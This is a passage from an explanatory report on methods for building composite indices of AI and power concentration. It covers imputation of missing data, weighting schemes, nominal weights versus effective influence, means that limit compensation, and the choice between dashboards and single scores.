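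The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so a builder who adds the ECI to a larger index shouldn't use ratios of its scores. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, scores 16 percent higher than GPT-5, at 150. If Epoch AI had set its anchors 100 points lower, at 30 and 50, the scores would be 74 and 50, a gap of 48 percent. The ECI also doesn't need a logarithmic transformation. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, so a steady rise in the ECI already reflects exponential growth in task length.

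Most importantly, the ECI measures capability, not power. It would rise even if every company's models improved equally and none gained an advantage. In terms of the power vector from the second section, a strong model is a base of power, like money or chips. The gap between developers is closer to what an index of concentration needs, and in October 2026 it was small. Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top position and that Google's best model tied with Anthropic's next best at 166.

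### Gaps in the data

Imputation means filling a gap with an estimate, and each method relies on an assumption about why the figure is missing. The OECD handbook distinguishes three situations. Figures may be missing completely at random, as when a clerk loses some forms. Whether a figure is missing may instead depend only on something the builder can observe. For example, if small firms answer surveys less often, but those that answer are typical of small firms, the builder can estimate the missing figures from the reported ones. Or it may depend on the missing value itself, as when people with high incomes decline to report them. Most imputation methods work only in the first two situations, and no statistical test can detect the third.

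AI data often fall into the third category. Companies decide what to disclose, and those with the most to hide or protect have a reason to disclose less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that data on training compute are much more limited for closed models, which companies don't release for others to run, especially recent ones. Data from poor countries have gaps because their statistical offices have less money to survey firms and workers. An index that drops these countries would mostly describe places where people already hold more economic power.

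Filling such gaps with averages hides concentration. Suppose three companies disclose computing capacity of 10, 12 and 14 units, and a fourth, which discloses nothing, has 40. If the index builder gives the fourth company the average of the other three, 12, the largest share of the total appears to be 29 percent when it is actually 53 percent.

Filling in a missing year can also distort an index. If the 2025 figure for political spending in the worked example were missing, a builder might use the midpoint between $50 million and $150 million. The index would then rise by 0.125 in both years, hiding the acceleration.

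Multiple imputation fills each gap with several plausible values, so it at least shows how much the result depends on the guess. It still assumes that the companies that report resemble those that don't. For a secretive company, the index builder can do better by taking the lowest and highest figures that outside evidence allows, such as chip sales or electricity use, and calculating the index with each to get a range of results. The published data should mark each estimate so that readers can tell it from a company's own figure.

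## Setting weights and finding what really drives the index

The worked example gives each indicator a weight of one third, and most readers would take that to mean that the three matter equally. In a weighted sum, a weight means something narrower. It is a rate of exchange: when indicator $i$ rises by one unit, the index stays the same only if indicator $j$ falls by

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j}$$

units. If labour's share had twice the weight of political spending, half a unit on the labour score would offset a whole unit on the spending score. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, use this kind of arithmetic to argue that weights measure trade-offs and not importance.

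The trade-off rate is easier to judge in real units. In the previous section, a fall of one percentage point in labour's share counted the same as $10 million of extra political spending. Doubling the weight of labour's share relative to political spending would raise that figure to $20 million. People who set these weights are therefore deciding how much extra political spending would be as worrying as workers losing one percent of national income, though few of them think of it that way.

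Some of the trade-offs implied by the weights are possible only in theory. The political spending score rises by 0.35 between 2025 and 2026. To offset that under equal weights, labour's share would have to rise by seven points in one year, but it normally moves by a fraction of a point.

### Ways of choosing the weights

Equal weighting is the most common scheme, according to Kovacic's *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Builders like it because it is simple and needs no agreement about what matters. But it makes the result depend on how many indicators each topic has. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes an index with 166 equally weighted indicators, 57 of them about the environment, which therefore gets 34 percent of the weight. In the worked example, splitting computing capacity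 into separate indicators for chips, data centres and cloud services would raise computing's weight from a third to three fifths. Giving each topic equal weight avoids this, but someone still has to decide what the topics are.

Principal component analysis takes the weights from the data by finding the weighted sum of the standardised indicators that varies most between countries and using its coefficients. Suppose chip ownership and cloud ownership have a correlation of 0.9, and neither is correlated with political influence. The weights are then 50 percent each for chip and cloud ownership and zero for political influence, which drops out of the index because it measures something the other two don't.

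Kovacic shows a milder version of this with the European Skills Index. Principal component analysis gives skills development a weight of 40 percent, skills activation 38 and skills matching 23. Skills matching already had the weakest correlation with the overall score, and these weights cut its squared correlation from 0.41 to 0.27. The index's developers instead gave skills matching the largest weight, 40 percent.

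Weights derived from correlations don't measure how much each indicator matters, which is a value judgement. Correlations show which indicators tend to occur together in a particular group of countries, and they would change if the group changed. Deriving weights this way makes sense for reflective indicators, which are effects of the thing being measured, but most indicators of AI and power are formative, meaning that they jointly define it.

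The same objection applies to weights chosen to spread the scores out. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* proposes choosing weights that separate the scored units as much as possible, within upper and lower limits that experts set for each weight. If AI had cut labour's share of income equally everywhere, that indicator would not separate the units, so its weight would fall to the lower limit, even though the cut would be the most important finding in the index.

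Another approach is to let every country have the weights that flatter it most, which specialists call "benefit of the doubt". The score of country $c$ is

$$CI_c = \max_{w}\ \frac{\sum_q w_q I_{q,c}}{\max_k \sum_q w_q I_{q,k}}$$

where $k$ runs over all the countries. The numerator is the country's own total, and the denominator is the best total that any country achieves with the same weights. The idea is that countries do well at the things they care about, so no government can complain that somebody else's priorities held it back. Without limits on the weights, however, any country that comes first on a single indicator can put all its weight there and score 1. Builders therefore usually restrict the weights, as in *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities*, which covers 393 municipalities and 16 indicators.

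Choosing the most flattering weights would not suit an index of AI and power, where a high score is bad, because those weights would give the lowest score.

 

In the worked example, a government that picked such weights afresh each year would put all the weight on political spending in 2024 and 2025 and all of it on labour's share in 2026. The index would be 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45 instead of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.58, so its rise would slow in 2026 instead of accelerating.

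Experts can also set the weights directly. In budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points, often 100, among the indicators, and the builder averages the answers. Kovacic advises against asking about more than ten indicators at a time, because the experts' reasoning becomes circular. Averages can also hide disagreement. When 42 experts from ten countries weighted the parts of a poverty assessment tool, Indian experts largely agreed with those from the rest of the world, but Chinese experts had very different views on ten of the parts. If half a panel splits its points between two indicators 80 to 20 and the other half 20 to 80, the average is an even split that no panellist supports. A panel on AI that includes company staff and trade unionists could easily divide like that, so the published results of the Delphi process planned for the AI Power Disparity Index would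 need to include the spread of answers too.

The analytic hierarchy process sets weights through paired comparisons. An expert compares two indicators at a time and says how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. In Kovacic's example, indicator 2 is three times as important as indicator 1, indicator 1 is five times as important as indicator 3, and indicator 2 is seven times as important as indicator 3. The resulting weights for indicators 1, 2 and 3 are about 28, 64 and 7 percent. The first two answers imply that indicator 2 is fifteen times as important as indicator 3, but the expert could not have given that answer because the scale stops at 9. The builder can measure such inconsistency and go back to the expert. The number of comparisons grows quickly, and ten indicators need 45.

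Public opinion has a better claim than expert opinion when the question is about values. The OECD's Better Life Index asks people to rate dimensions of life, and Sahoo would have citizen assemblies set the weights. People differ in what they find important, so the builder again has to decide how to combine their answers. The wording of the question matters even more. Answers to "How important is labour's share?" have no clear link to an exchange rate, whereas answers to "How much extra political spending would worry you as much as workers losing one percent of national income?" give the number that the formula uses. Many people would find the second question hard to answer. Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, makes it easier by having people choose between complete scenarios and working out the exchange rates from their choices.

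Finally, a builder can choose the weights that best predict an outcome, as Mouchel and colleagues did when they fitted exposure scores to Claude use. This works if the outcome measures the construct well, but then the builder could often publish the outcome instead of an index. There is no agreed outcome measure for power, and a few years of data from one country would be too little to estimate the weights anyway.

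For an index of AI and power, surveying the public about trade-offs seems the most defensible of these methods, because weights represent trade-offs and the public is the right group to judge them. Equal weights are an acceptable placeholder until someone does such a survey.

### Nominal weights and effective influence

Whatever method a builder uses, the weights don't show which indicators drive the scores. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, compared the two in six published indices and found that they rarely match. They measure an indicator's effective influence with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

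$$S_i = \frac{V_{x_i}\big(E(y \mid x_i)\big)}{V(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the index, $x_i$ is the score on indicator $i$, and $V$ is the variance. $E(y \mid x_i)$ is the average index score of countries with a given score on the indicator. To estimate it, a researcher plots the index against the indicator and draws a smooth curve through the points. The researcher then divides the variance of the curve's values by the variance of the index. This ratio is the fraction of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if every country had the same score on the indicator. When the curve is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the index.

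For indicators with no correlation between them, the formula reduces to

$$S_i = \frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{\sum_h w_h^2\sigma_h^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of indicator $i$. Take two such indicators with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The weights cancel, and the influences are

$$S_1 = \frac{1}{1+4} = 0.20 \qquad S_2 = \frac{4}{1+4} = 0.80$$

One of the two indicators accounts for 80 percent of the index's variance, although both have the same weight. This is common because min-max scaling puts indicators on the same range but leaves their standard deviations different.

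Standardising the indicators removes that problem but not the effect of correlation between them. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, all standardised and equally weighted. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, the correlation ratio is 0.66 for teaching, 0.66 for administration and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, even though their weights are equal.

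By contrast, unequal weights made almost no difference in the 2009 Human Development Index. Life expectancy had a weight of one third and school enrolment one ninth, yet holding life expectancy fixed would have removed 80 percent of the index's variance, and holding enrolment fixed would have removed 81 percent. The index's four indicators correlate so strongly that each orders countries in much the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the 2010 version, which had three equally weighted dimensions, the dimensions' influence matched their declared weights much more closely.

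University rankings had larger mismatches. The table shows the weights in the 2008 Times Higher Education ranking of 400 universities. Correlation ratios add up to more than 1 when indicators overlap, so Saltelli and colleagues rescaled them to total 100 percent.

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Effective influence |
|---|---|---|
| Academics' opinion | 40% | 36% |
| Citations per member of staff | 20% | 17% |
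| Staff-student ratio | 20% | 9% |
| Employers' opinion | 10% | 24% |
| International students | 5% | 7% |
| International staff | 5% | 5% |

In one university ranking, employers' opinion had more than twice the influence its declared weight implied, and the staff-student ratio, the ranking's main measure of teaching, had less than half. In the Shanghai ranking, the declared weights were 10 or 20 percent, but every indicator's actual influence was between 15 and 19 percent.

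These comparisons slightly exaggerate the mismatch between weight and influence, because the correlation ratio depends on the square of the weight. Even when two indicators are standardised and uncorrelated, weights of two thirds and one third give them influences of 80 and 20 percent. But this doesn't explain why the staff-student ratio had about half the influence of citations, since the two had the same weight.

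### Repairing the weights

Paruolo and colleagues derived a formula for the weights that would give each part of an index its intended influence, and tried it on five of the indices they studied. Four needed at least one negative weight, which would mean, for example, lowering a university's score when it improved on that measure. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights. It had given two of its five parts, sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world", a weight of two sevenths each. The first accounted for about two thirds of the variance and the second for less than a tenth, because the parts partly conflicted. Restoring the intended balance required weights of 0.16 and 0.41 respectively.

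*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) provides three tools for measuring and adjusting each indicator's influence on the index. The first estimates the correlation ratio with a margin of error. The second splits an indicator's influence into a part that comes from its correlation with other indicators and a part that is its own. If nearly all of the influence comes from correlation, changing the indicator's weight will have little effect. The third searches by computer for the weights that bring influence as close as possible to the target.

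Becker and colleagues' results show how badly a search for weights that give each part of an index its intended influence can go wrong. The Resource Governance Index rates 58 countries on how openly they manage oil, gas and mining. It has four parts, with a weight of 0.4 for reporting practices and 0.2 for each of the others. Because the parts correlate strongly, reporting practices had 30 percent of the influence instead of 40. Hitting the target exactly required weights of 0.12, 1.30, −0.46 and 0.05. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices, and South Africa fell 31 places. The Good Country Index rates what 125 countries contribute to the rest of the world. Its part on international peace and security correlates negatively with the other six, and with negative weights ruled out, the best weight for that part was at or near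 zero.

The search worked well for the Water Retention Index, which rates how well 4,789 European drainage basins hold water. Its five indicators correlate only weakly, and modest changes to the weights gave them all equal influence. Becker and colleagues recommend using the results to learn about an index rather than adopting the new weights blindly. An AI index could be easy or hard to balance, depending on how strongly its indicators correlate. Political influence and labour's share may be nearly unrelated across countries, while measures of who owns chips, data centres and cloud services are probably correlated. Merging those three into one indicator before setting weights would remove much of the difficulty.

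### What drives a change over time

The correlation ratio explains differences between countries, and it is of little use for one country over a few years. All three indicators in the worked example rise steadily, so each of them tracks the index closely. Their squared correlations with it are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, which would suggest that they have equal influence. A better measure is each indicator's share of the index's rise:

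$$\text{share}_q = \frac{w_q\,(I_{q,2026} - I_{q,2024})}{CI_{2026} - CI_{2024}}$$

| Indicator | Rise in score, 2024 to 2026 | Share of the index's rise, equal weights | Weight needed for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five owners' share of AI computing | 0.20 | 27% | 19% |
| Labour's share of national income | 0.05 | 7% | 74% |
| Political spending by AI companies | 0.50 | 67% | 7% |

Political spending accounts for two thirds of the rise in the index, and the only indicator about workers accounts for one fifteenth. A headline such as "AI is shifting power away from workers" would be technically consistent with the index, but the rise mostly reflects lobbying.

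Equal shares would require the weights in the last column. The index would then rise by 0.11 instead of 0.25, and one point of labour's share would count as much as $100 million of political spending instead of $10 million.

Giving each component an equal share of the index's change is usually a poor goal, because it puts most of the weight on whatever moved least. If labour's share had fallen by a tenth of a point instead of a full point, it would need 97 percent of the weight, and a small revision by the statistical office could swing the whole index. If it had risen, it would need a negative weight, so workers' gains would count as a loss of power. The weights would also change every year as the latest data came in. And if AI companies really tripled their political spending while wages barely moved, the index ought to rise mainly because of political spending.

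The shares are still worth calculating, because they can expose a trade-off that nobody would have chosen. A builder who is surprised to find lobbying behind two thirds of the rise should ask whether $10 million of lobbying should count as much as one point of labour's share. The builder may then change the weights or the goalposts, but should base any change on a view about how much each shift matters. The published index should include the shares for each year. In the worked example, political spending accounts for 55 percent of the first year's rise and 74 percent of the second's.

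### Letting the reader choose

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool lets users change the weights it uses to rank countries by their activity in AI. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 36 countries and 42 indicators grouped into eight "pillars". Users can move a slider from 0 to 10 for each pillar and each indicator. The default weights are the medians of the weights that four senior members of the team chose.

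Those default weights reflect data coverage as well as importance. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave each a weight of 2, against 10 for research and development, because the data covered some countries much better than others. The share of job adverts requiring AI skills got a weight of zero because only 39 percent of the countries had figures. Reducing the weight of poor data is reasonable, but readers then can't tell whether a low weight reflects a judgment about importance or a shortage of data.

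The nested weights also create trade-offs between indicators that few users will notice. Whether a country has a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no question, makes up 4.4 percent of the total, more than the number of notable AI models it has produced (3.7 percent) or private investment in AI (3.6 percent). If nearly every country has a strategy, the indicator will have little effect on the ranking despite its weight, but a country without one could lose more points than it earns for all the notable models it has produced.

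The sliders make the value judgements visible, as Sen wanted, and let people test how much a result depends on them. The tool's sub-indices suggest how much difference this can make. On the overall index for 2023, the United States scored 70.06 and the United Kingdom 27.21, but on the sub-index for policy, governance and public engagement they scored 63.14 and 60.21. Someone who cares mainly about governance would see the two countries as nearly equal, while the default weights put the United States far ahead. Fattorini and colleagues warn that further down the table, where scores are close together, small changes in weights can move a country by several places.

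However, a slider sets only a nominal weight, which may not match the indicator's actual influence on the index. Users also can't add indicators or change the goalposts. A rival index from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China has 41 indicators, some of them on international cooperation. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), a newspaper report on its release, puts the American lead over China at 22.02 points for 2023 and 17.95 for 2025. Stanford's figure for 2023 was about 30. The gaps are not strictly comparable because the two scales differ, but no setting of Stanford's sliders could reproduce the Chinese index.

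The choice of indicators can matter as much as the weights. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that Stanford reduced the scored indicators from 42 to 23 for its 2025 release. India rose from fourth in the 2024 release to third, while its score fell from 25.54 to 21.59. The article celebrates the higher rank, which comes from the default weights, the ones that in practice reach the public. A government that dislikes its rank can also move the sliders that set the weights until it finds a better rank to publish.

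A more useful control would let users set exchange rates between indicators, such as how many new AI models are worth as much as a billion dollars of investment. It would then show how much each indicator contributes to the gap between two countries or to the change since last year.

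## Combining indicators, and when not to

Setting an exchange rate between two indicators means assuming that one can make up for the other, which specialists call compensation. In a weighted sum it always can, at the same rate however extreme either indicator becomes. The OECD handbook gives the example of a hypothetical index of inequality, environmental damage, income and unemployment. A country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average as one that scores 6 on all four, although living conditions in the two would be very different.

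### Multiplying instead of adding

The geometric mean reduces compensation by multiplying the scores:

$$CI = I_1^{w_1} \times I_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times I_Q^{w_Q}$$

With an equally weighted geometric mean, the first country in the handbook's example scores 2.14 and the second still scores 6. A country also gains most by improving its lowest scores. An extra point on the second indicator raises the first country's index by 19 percent and the second country's by 4 percent.

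The United Nations Development Programme switched the Human Development Index (HDI) to this rule in its 2010 revision. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the old and new formulas:

$$H_{old} = \tfrac{1}{3}(I_{LE} + I_S + I_Y) \qquad H_{new} = I_{LE}^{1/3} \times I_S^{1/3} \times I_Y^{1/3}$$

Here $I_{LE}$, $I_S$ and $I_Y$ are the scores for life expectancy, schooling and income. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70 from the old formula and 0.62 from the new one. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, from the New York University research institute NYU DRI, a defender of the change argued that the less a country has of something, the more it gains from an improvement. Even a critic of the new formula, writing in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), agreed that the old one was flawed because it let high scores offset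 low ones without limit.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) applies the same idea to AI. It rates systems on ten axes, such as planning, memory and control of a physical body, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean so that lopsided systems score lower. With equal weights, a system that scored 0.9 on nine axes and 0.01 on physical control would get 0.57, compared with 0.81 from an ordinary average. Chojecki calls this rule non-compensatory, but high scores still partly offset a low one. The penalty makes sense for judging how general a system is, but it would mislead anyone who read the index as a measure of danger, because an AI system can do a lot of harm without a body.

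### When a high score means danger

The same problem affects any index of power concentration, including the worked example, because a high score is bad. Suppose a balanced country scores 0.5 on all three indicators and a lopsided one scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, but the lopsided country's geometric mean is

$$(0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 0.36$$

The country with one danger close to its upper goalpost therefore looks safer than the balanced one. If the builder instead subtracts each score from 1, so that a high score means safety, the lopsided country's scores become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their geometric mean is still 0.36, but it now measures safety. The equivalent danger score is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, which makes the lopsided country look more dangerous than the balanced one.

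With equal weights, a small rise in a score changes the geometric mean in inverse proportion to that score, so a rise from 0.1 counts nine times as much as an equally small rise from 0.9. This steers governments towards improving their weakest area when the scores measure achievements, but towards reducing their smallest danger when the scores measure dangers. If the lopsided country cut its lowest danger score from 0.1 to 0.05, its index would fall by 0.07, whereas cutting its highest from 0.9 to 0.85 would lower the index by less than 0.01.

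Zeros make this worse, because a single zero makes a geometric mean 0. If five companies owned all the computing capacity and labour's share had reached its worst goalpost, but AI companies spent nothing on politics, the geometric mean on the danger scale would be 0. On the reversed scale, a single danger score of 1 pushes the whole index to 1. The reversed version also fails if the index lets danger scores pass 1, because the matching safety score is then negative.

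### Choosing how much the extremes count

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, the power means:

$$M_p = \left(w_1 I_1^{\,p} + w_2 I_2^{\,p} + \dots + w_Q I_Q^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power $p$ sets how much high scores count relative to low ones. At $p = 1$ the formula is the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. The result approaches the highest score as $p$ goes to infinity and the lowest as $p$ goes to negative infinity. With $p = 2$, a small rise from 0.9 counts nine times as much as an equal rise from 0.1, whereas with the geometric mean the rise from 0.1 counts nine times as much.

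| Rule, applied to danger scores | Lopsided country (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | Worked example, 2026 (0.53, 0.45, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Power mean, $p = 2$ | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Geometric mean on the reversed scale | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.75 |

All six rules give the balanced country 0.5. Except for the minimum and maximum, they also nearly agree on the worked example, because its scores are fairly close together. The choice of rule matters most when one dimension scores far above the others, which is when people would most want to rely on an index of concentrated power.

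The builder should decide whether one extreme dimension is enough to cause harm, publish that view, and use it to choose both the direction of the scale and the exponent of the power mean. If the builder thinks a company controlling nearly all AI chips could dictate terms to everybody else without any lobbying, the exponent should be above 1 on a danger scale or below 1 on a safety scale.

Some harms occur only when several conditions hold at once. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, for example, requires both severe disempowerment and irreversibility. If the builder scores those two conditions separately, the geometric mean on the danger scale is the right choice. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 then give 0.3, whereas the arithmetic mean would give 0.5. Using the arithmetic mean is also a judgment, because it treats a tenth of a point as equally important at every level.

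An index builder could ask the public what equal score on all three indicators would be as bad as scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. An answer of 0.5 implies the arithmetic mean, and 0.6 implies a power mean with an exponent of about 2. Few people would answer 0.9, which implies using the maximum.

*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) mentions a proposal to judge a country's human development by its weakest score, which is the same rule as taking the maximum, applied to a scale of achievements. The drawback of using the maximum to track change is that the indicator that determines the index can change without notice. In the worked example, the highest score comes from labour's share in 2024, computing capacity in 2025 and political spending in 2026.

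### Counting wins

Some rules rank countries without averaging their scores. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, argue that anyone who wants weights to express importance has to use such a rule, because the weights in a weighted sum can only be rates of exchange between indicators. They recommend methods that descend from the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century work on voting, with indicators as the voters and countries as the candidates. For each pair of countries, the builder adds up the weights of the indicators on which each country scores higher, and the country with the larger total wins the comparison.

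These pairwise contests can form a cycle. Suppose the first indicator ranks three countries in the order X, Y, Z, the second ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. With equal weights, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two indicators to one. One solution is to list every possible ranking, add up the weights of the indicators that agree with it on each pair of countries, and pick the ranking with the highest total. In this example, three rankings tie. Five countries have 120 possible rankings and ten have about 3.6 million, so this method soon requires a lot of computation.

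Munda and Nardo point out that these rules accept any kind of measurement, including orderings, but can lose information about the size of differences. That loss is serious for an index of concentrated power. Suppose country X has danger scores of 1.00, 0.30 and 0.30, and country Y has 0.20, 0.31 and 0.31. Y ranks as more dangerous because it scores higher on two of the three indicators, even though X has reached the upper goalpost on the other. Ruling out compensation therefore doesn't guarantee that an index will respond to extremes.

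These rules also cannot measure a trend. All three indicators in the worked example rise every year, so the result is only that 2026 is worse than 2025 and 2025 is worse than 2024. Condorcet's method is more useful when only the order is meaningful, such as when experts rank companies by their influence on a government.

### Dimensions that reinforce one another

The OECD handbook explains that adding scores is valid only if the trade-off between any two indicators doesn't depend on the others, which means that the dimensions can't interact. Its counterexample is air pollution, where several acidifying gases together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects.

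Economic and political power probably interact too. A company with a lot of money and no political contacts has limited influence over the law, as does a well-connected company with no money, but a company with both could shape the rules of its own market. A builder can add a term for this:

$$CI = 0.4\,E + 0.4\,P + 0.2\,(E \times P)$$

where $E$ is the economic score and $P$ the political one. A country with a score of 0.8 on one and 0 on the other gets 0.32. With 0.8 on both, it gets 0.77, well over twice as much. The weight of 0.2 is invented, and no existing data could settle it, so a builder who adds such a term has one more value judgement to defend.

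Economic and political power can also reinforce each other over time, as when profits pay for lobbying. An index that adds the two would include both increases without showing that one paid for the other. A simpler option is to publish a separate figure, such as the share of AI companies' political spending that comes from the five largest owners of computing capacity. If that share rises, the two kinds of power are becoming more concentrated in the same companies.

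### The case against combining

Ravallion coined the term "mashup index" for a composite index whose builder is free to choose both the indicators and the weights, with little guidance from theory or established practice. Gross domestic product isn't a mashup index because prices supply its weights, but an index of AI and power would be one.

Ravallion mainly objects that mashups contain trade-offs their builders never examined. The Multidimensional Poverty Index covers ten kinds of deprivation, and it gives the death of a child the same weight as three others combined: a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and the lack of basic possessions such as a radio or a bicycle.

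Ravallion found a similar problem in the new HDI. The 2010 index implied that an extra year of life expectancy was worth about 50 cents of yearly income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Because the index multiplied its component scores and Zimbabwe's income score was so low, gains in health barely raised its total. Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. In VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, he separated the effects of the 2010 changes and found that the geometric mean, not the new goalposts, had caused the large fall in the value of longevity in poor countries. The geometric mean was meant to stop countries from neglecting their weak points, but it gave the poorest country almost no credit in the index for helping its people live longer.

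The HDI's designers objected that the index was never a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs don't measure what a life is worth. Ravallion answered that he was only describing the value of a year of life implied by the index, and that readers need to know this value before they trust the index. His argument is stronger, because an index changes when its components change, whatever its designers intended.

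Ravallion also doubts that a total score helps anybody make policy. A poor district with good schools and clinics can have the same poverty score as a district with decent incomes but no clinic. A government that can give each district either cash or better public services can't tell from the score what each one needs. It has to look at the components, so he asks what purpose adding them up served.

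Green (2010), in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index*, published a reply by Sabina Alkire, who helped design the index. She argued that it has a meaning of its own and that anyone can break it down into its parts. The second argument partly concedes Ravallion's point, since readers would then be relying on the parts. The first is stronger than it looks, because the index starts from individual households and can therefore count those with several deprivations at once. A dashboard showing that 30 percent of households lack schooling and 30 percent lack clean water does not show whether they are the same households.

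The same gap would affect an AI dashboard. Suppose the leading company has 60 percent of the market in chips, in cloud services and in AI models. These three shares look the same whether one company leads all three markets or a different company leads each. If the builder averages each company's shares across the markets, the largest average is 60 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second, provided that each leader in the second case sells nothing in the other two markets. This is a good reason to combine some indicators for each company before calculating anything for the country.

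Ravallion himself doesn't want to abandon mashup indices. He wants clearer warnings to users and more scrutiny of the trade-offs.

### Keeping exposure and resilience apart

Manning and Aguirre (2026), for example, stop at two numbers in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* Their adaptive capacity index estimates how well workers in 356 American occupations could cope with losing their jobs. Its four components are savings that workers can easily draw on, how well their skills transfer to other occupations (especially growing ones), how dense the job market is where they live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. They average the z-scores of the four components with equal weights and convert the result to a percentile. An occupation at 0.75 therefore has a higher capacity than the occupations of 75 percent of workers.

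In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compare their index of workers' capacity to adapt with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce in the sample, are in occupations in the lowest quarter for capacity. Most of these jobs are clerical and administrative, and 86 percent of the workers in them are women.

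A single score for the whole exposed group would have hidden the 6.1 million, since about 70 percent of the group is fairly well placed. Scoring each occupation avoids that but loses other information. For shading the dots on a chart, Manning and Aguirre do merge the two measures:

$$\text{vulnerability} = \sqrt{(1 - \text{capacity}) \times \text{exposure}}$$

This is a geometric mean on a danger scale, and it suits the purpose because the risk of a costly job loss to AI depends on both exposure and a lack of means to adapt. Web designers, with an exposure of 0.68 and a capacity of 1.00, score 0, while general secretaries, at 0.59 and 0.14, score 0.71. But the merged score can't distinguish an occupation with an exposure of 0.20 and no capacity from one with an exposure of 0.50 and a capacity of 0.60, since both score 0.45. Workers in the first would struggle after any job loss and mainly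 need a better safety net. AI is the larger concern for workers in the second, and it would make more sense to watch whether their employers are still hiring.

Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that their capacity index also loses information about its components. Large savings can offset skills that don't transfer, as can happen with any of its four parts. Occupational averages hide differences between people. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent their career at one small company in a smaller market.

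Manning and Aguirre's count of vulnerable workers depends heavily on where the cutoff falls. Three occupations within 0.03 of the 0.25 cutoff on the capacity index make up 3.8 million of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers: general office clerks (0.22, with 2.5 million workers), medical secretaries (0.23) and insurance sales agents (0.24). In another version of the study, which covers 300 occupations, they count 34.7 million highly exposed workers, 23.9 million of them with above-median capacity, but only 3.3 million vulnerable ones. The vulnerable group is nearly halved, while the other two figures fall by about a tenth or less. Publishing both axes lets readers see how many people are close to the cutoff.

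### Dashboard, sub-indices or one number

Officials who can act on only one part of the problem need a dashboard that shows each indicator separately. A competition authority can influence who owns computing capacity and a labour ministry can influence hiring, but neither can act on an average of the two. Researchers also need the separate indicators. Ravallion suggests that anyone using an index to explain an outcome such as economic growth should instead put its components into the statistical model, so that their weights are estimated from the data.

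The best main format for an AI index seems to be a few sub-indices, for example one each for economic power, political power and displaced work. This format would probably best serve members of parliament and journalists who follow AI, because three numbers fit into a news story and nobody has to decide how much lobbying equals a fall in wages. The trade-offs between indicators within each sub-index are also easier to defend, since chips, data centres and cloud services have more in common with one another than with election spending.

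A single number is worth adding for readers who will look at nothing else, if the builder has stated a view of harm and published the sub-indices beside it. On Chojecki's scale, an AI system has to pass a threshold on the separate axes to reach a higher level, whatever its overall score. A similar safeguard for a danger index would be an alert whenever any one score passes a set value. With that value at 0.7, the worked example would have triggered an alert for political spending in 2026, when the average was only 0.58.

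## How uncertain the number is and how to report it

The worked example's score of 0.58 for 2026 could be wrong for several reasons. The raw figures may contain errors. Experts or AI models may disagree in their ratings, as three AI models did when their average exposure scores for the same jobs ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. The builder also made choices, such as the upper goalpost for political spending, that another careful builder would have made differently.

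Better data collection reduces errors in the figures. Adding raters helps if their mistakes are random. But if half of a panel takes "influence" to mean money and the other half takes it to mean contacts, a larger panel only gives a more stable average of two different things. No amount of data can settle whether the goalpost should be $200 million or $400 million.

### Data errors and formula changes in one index

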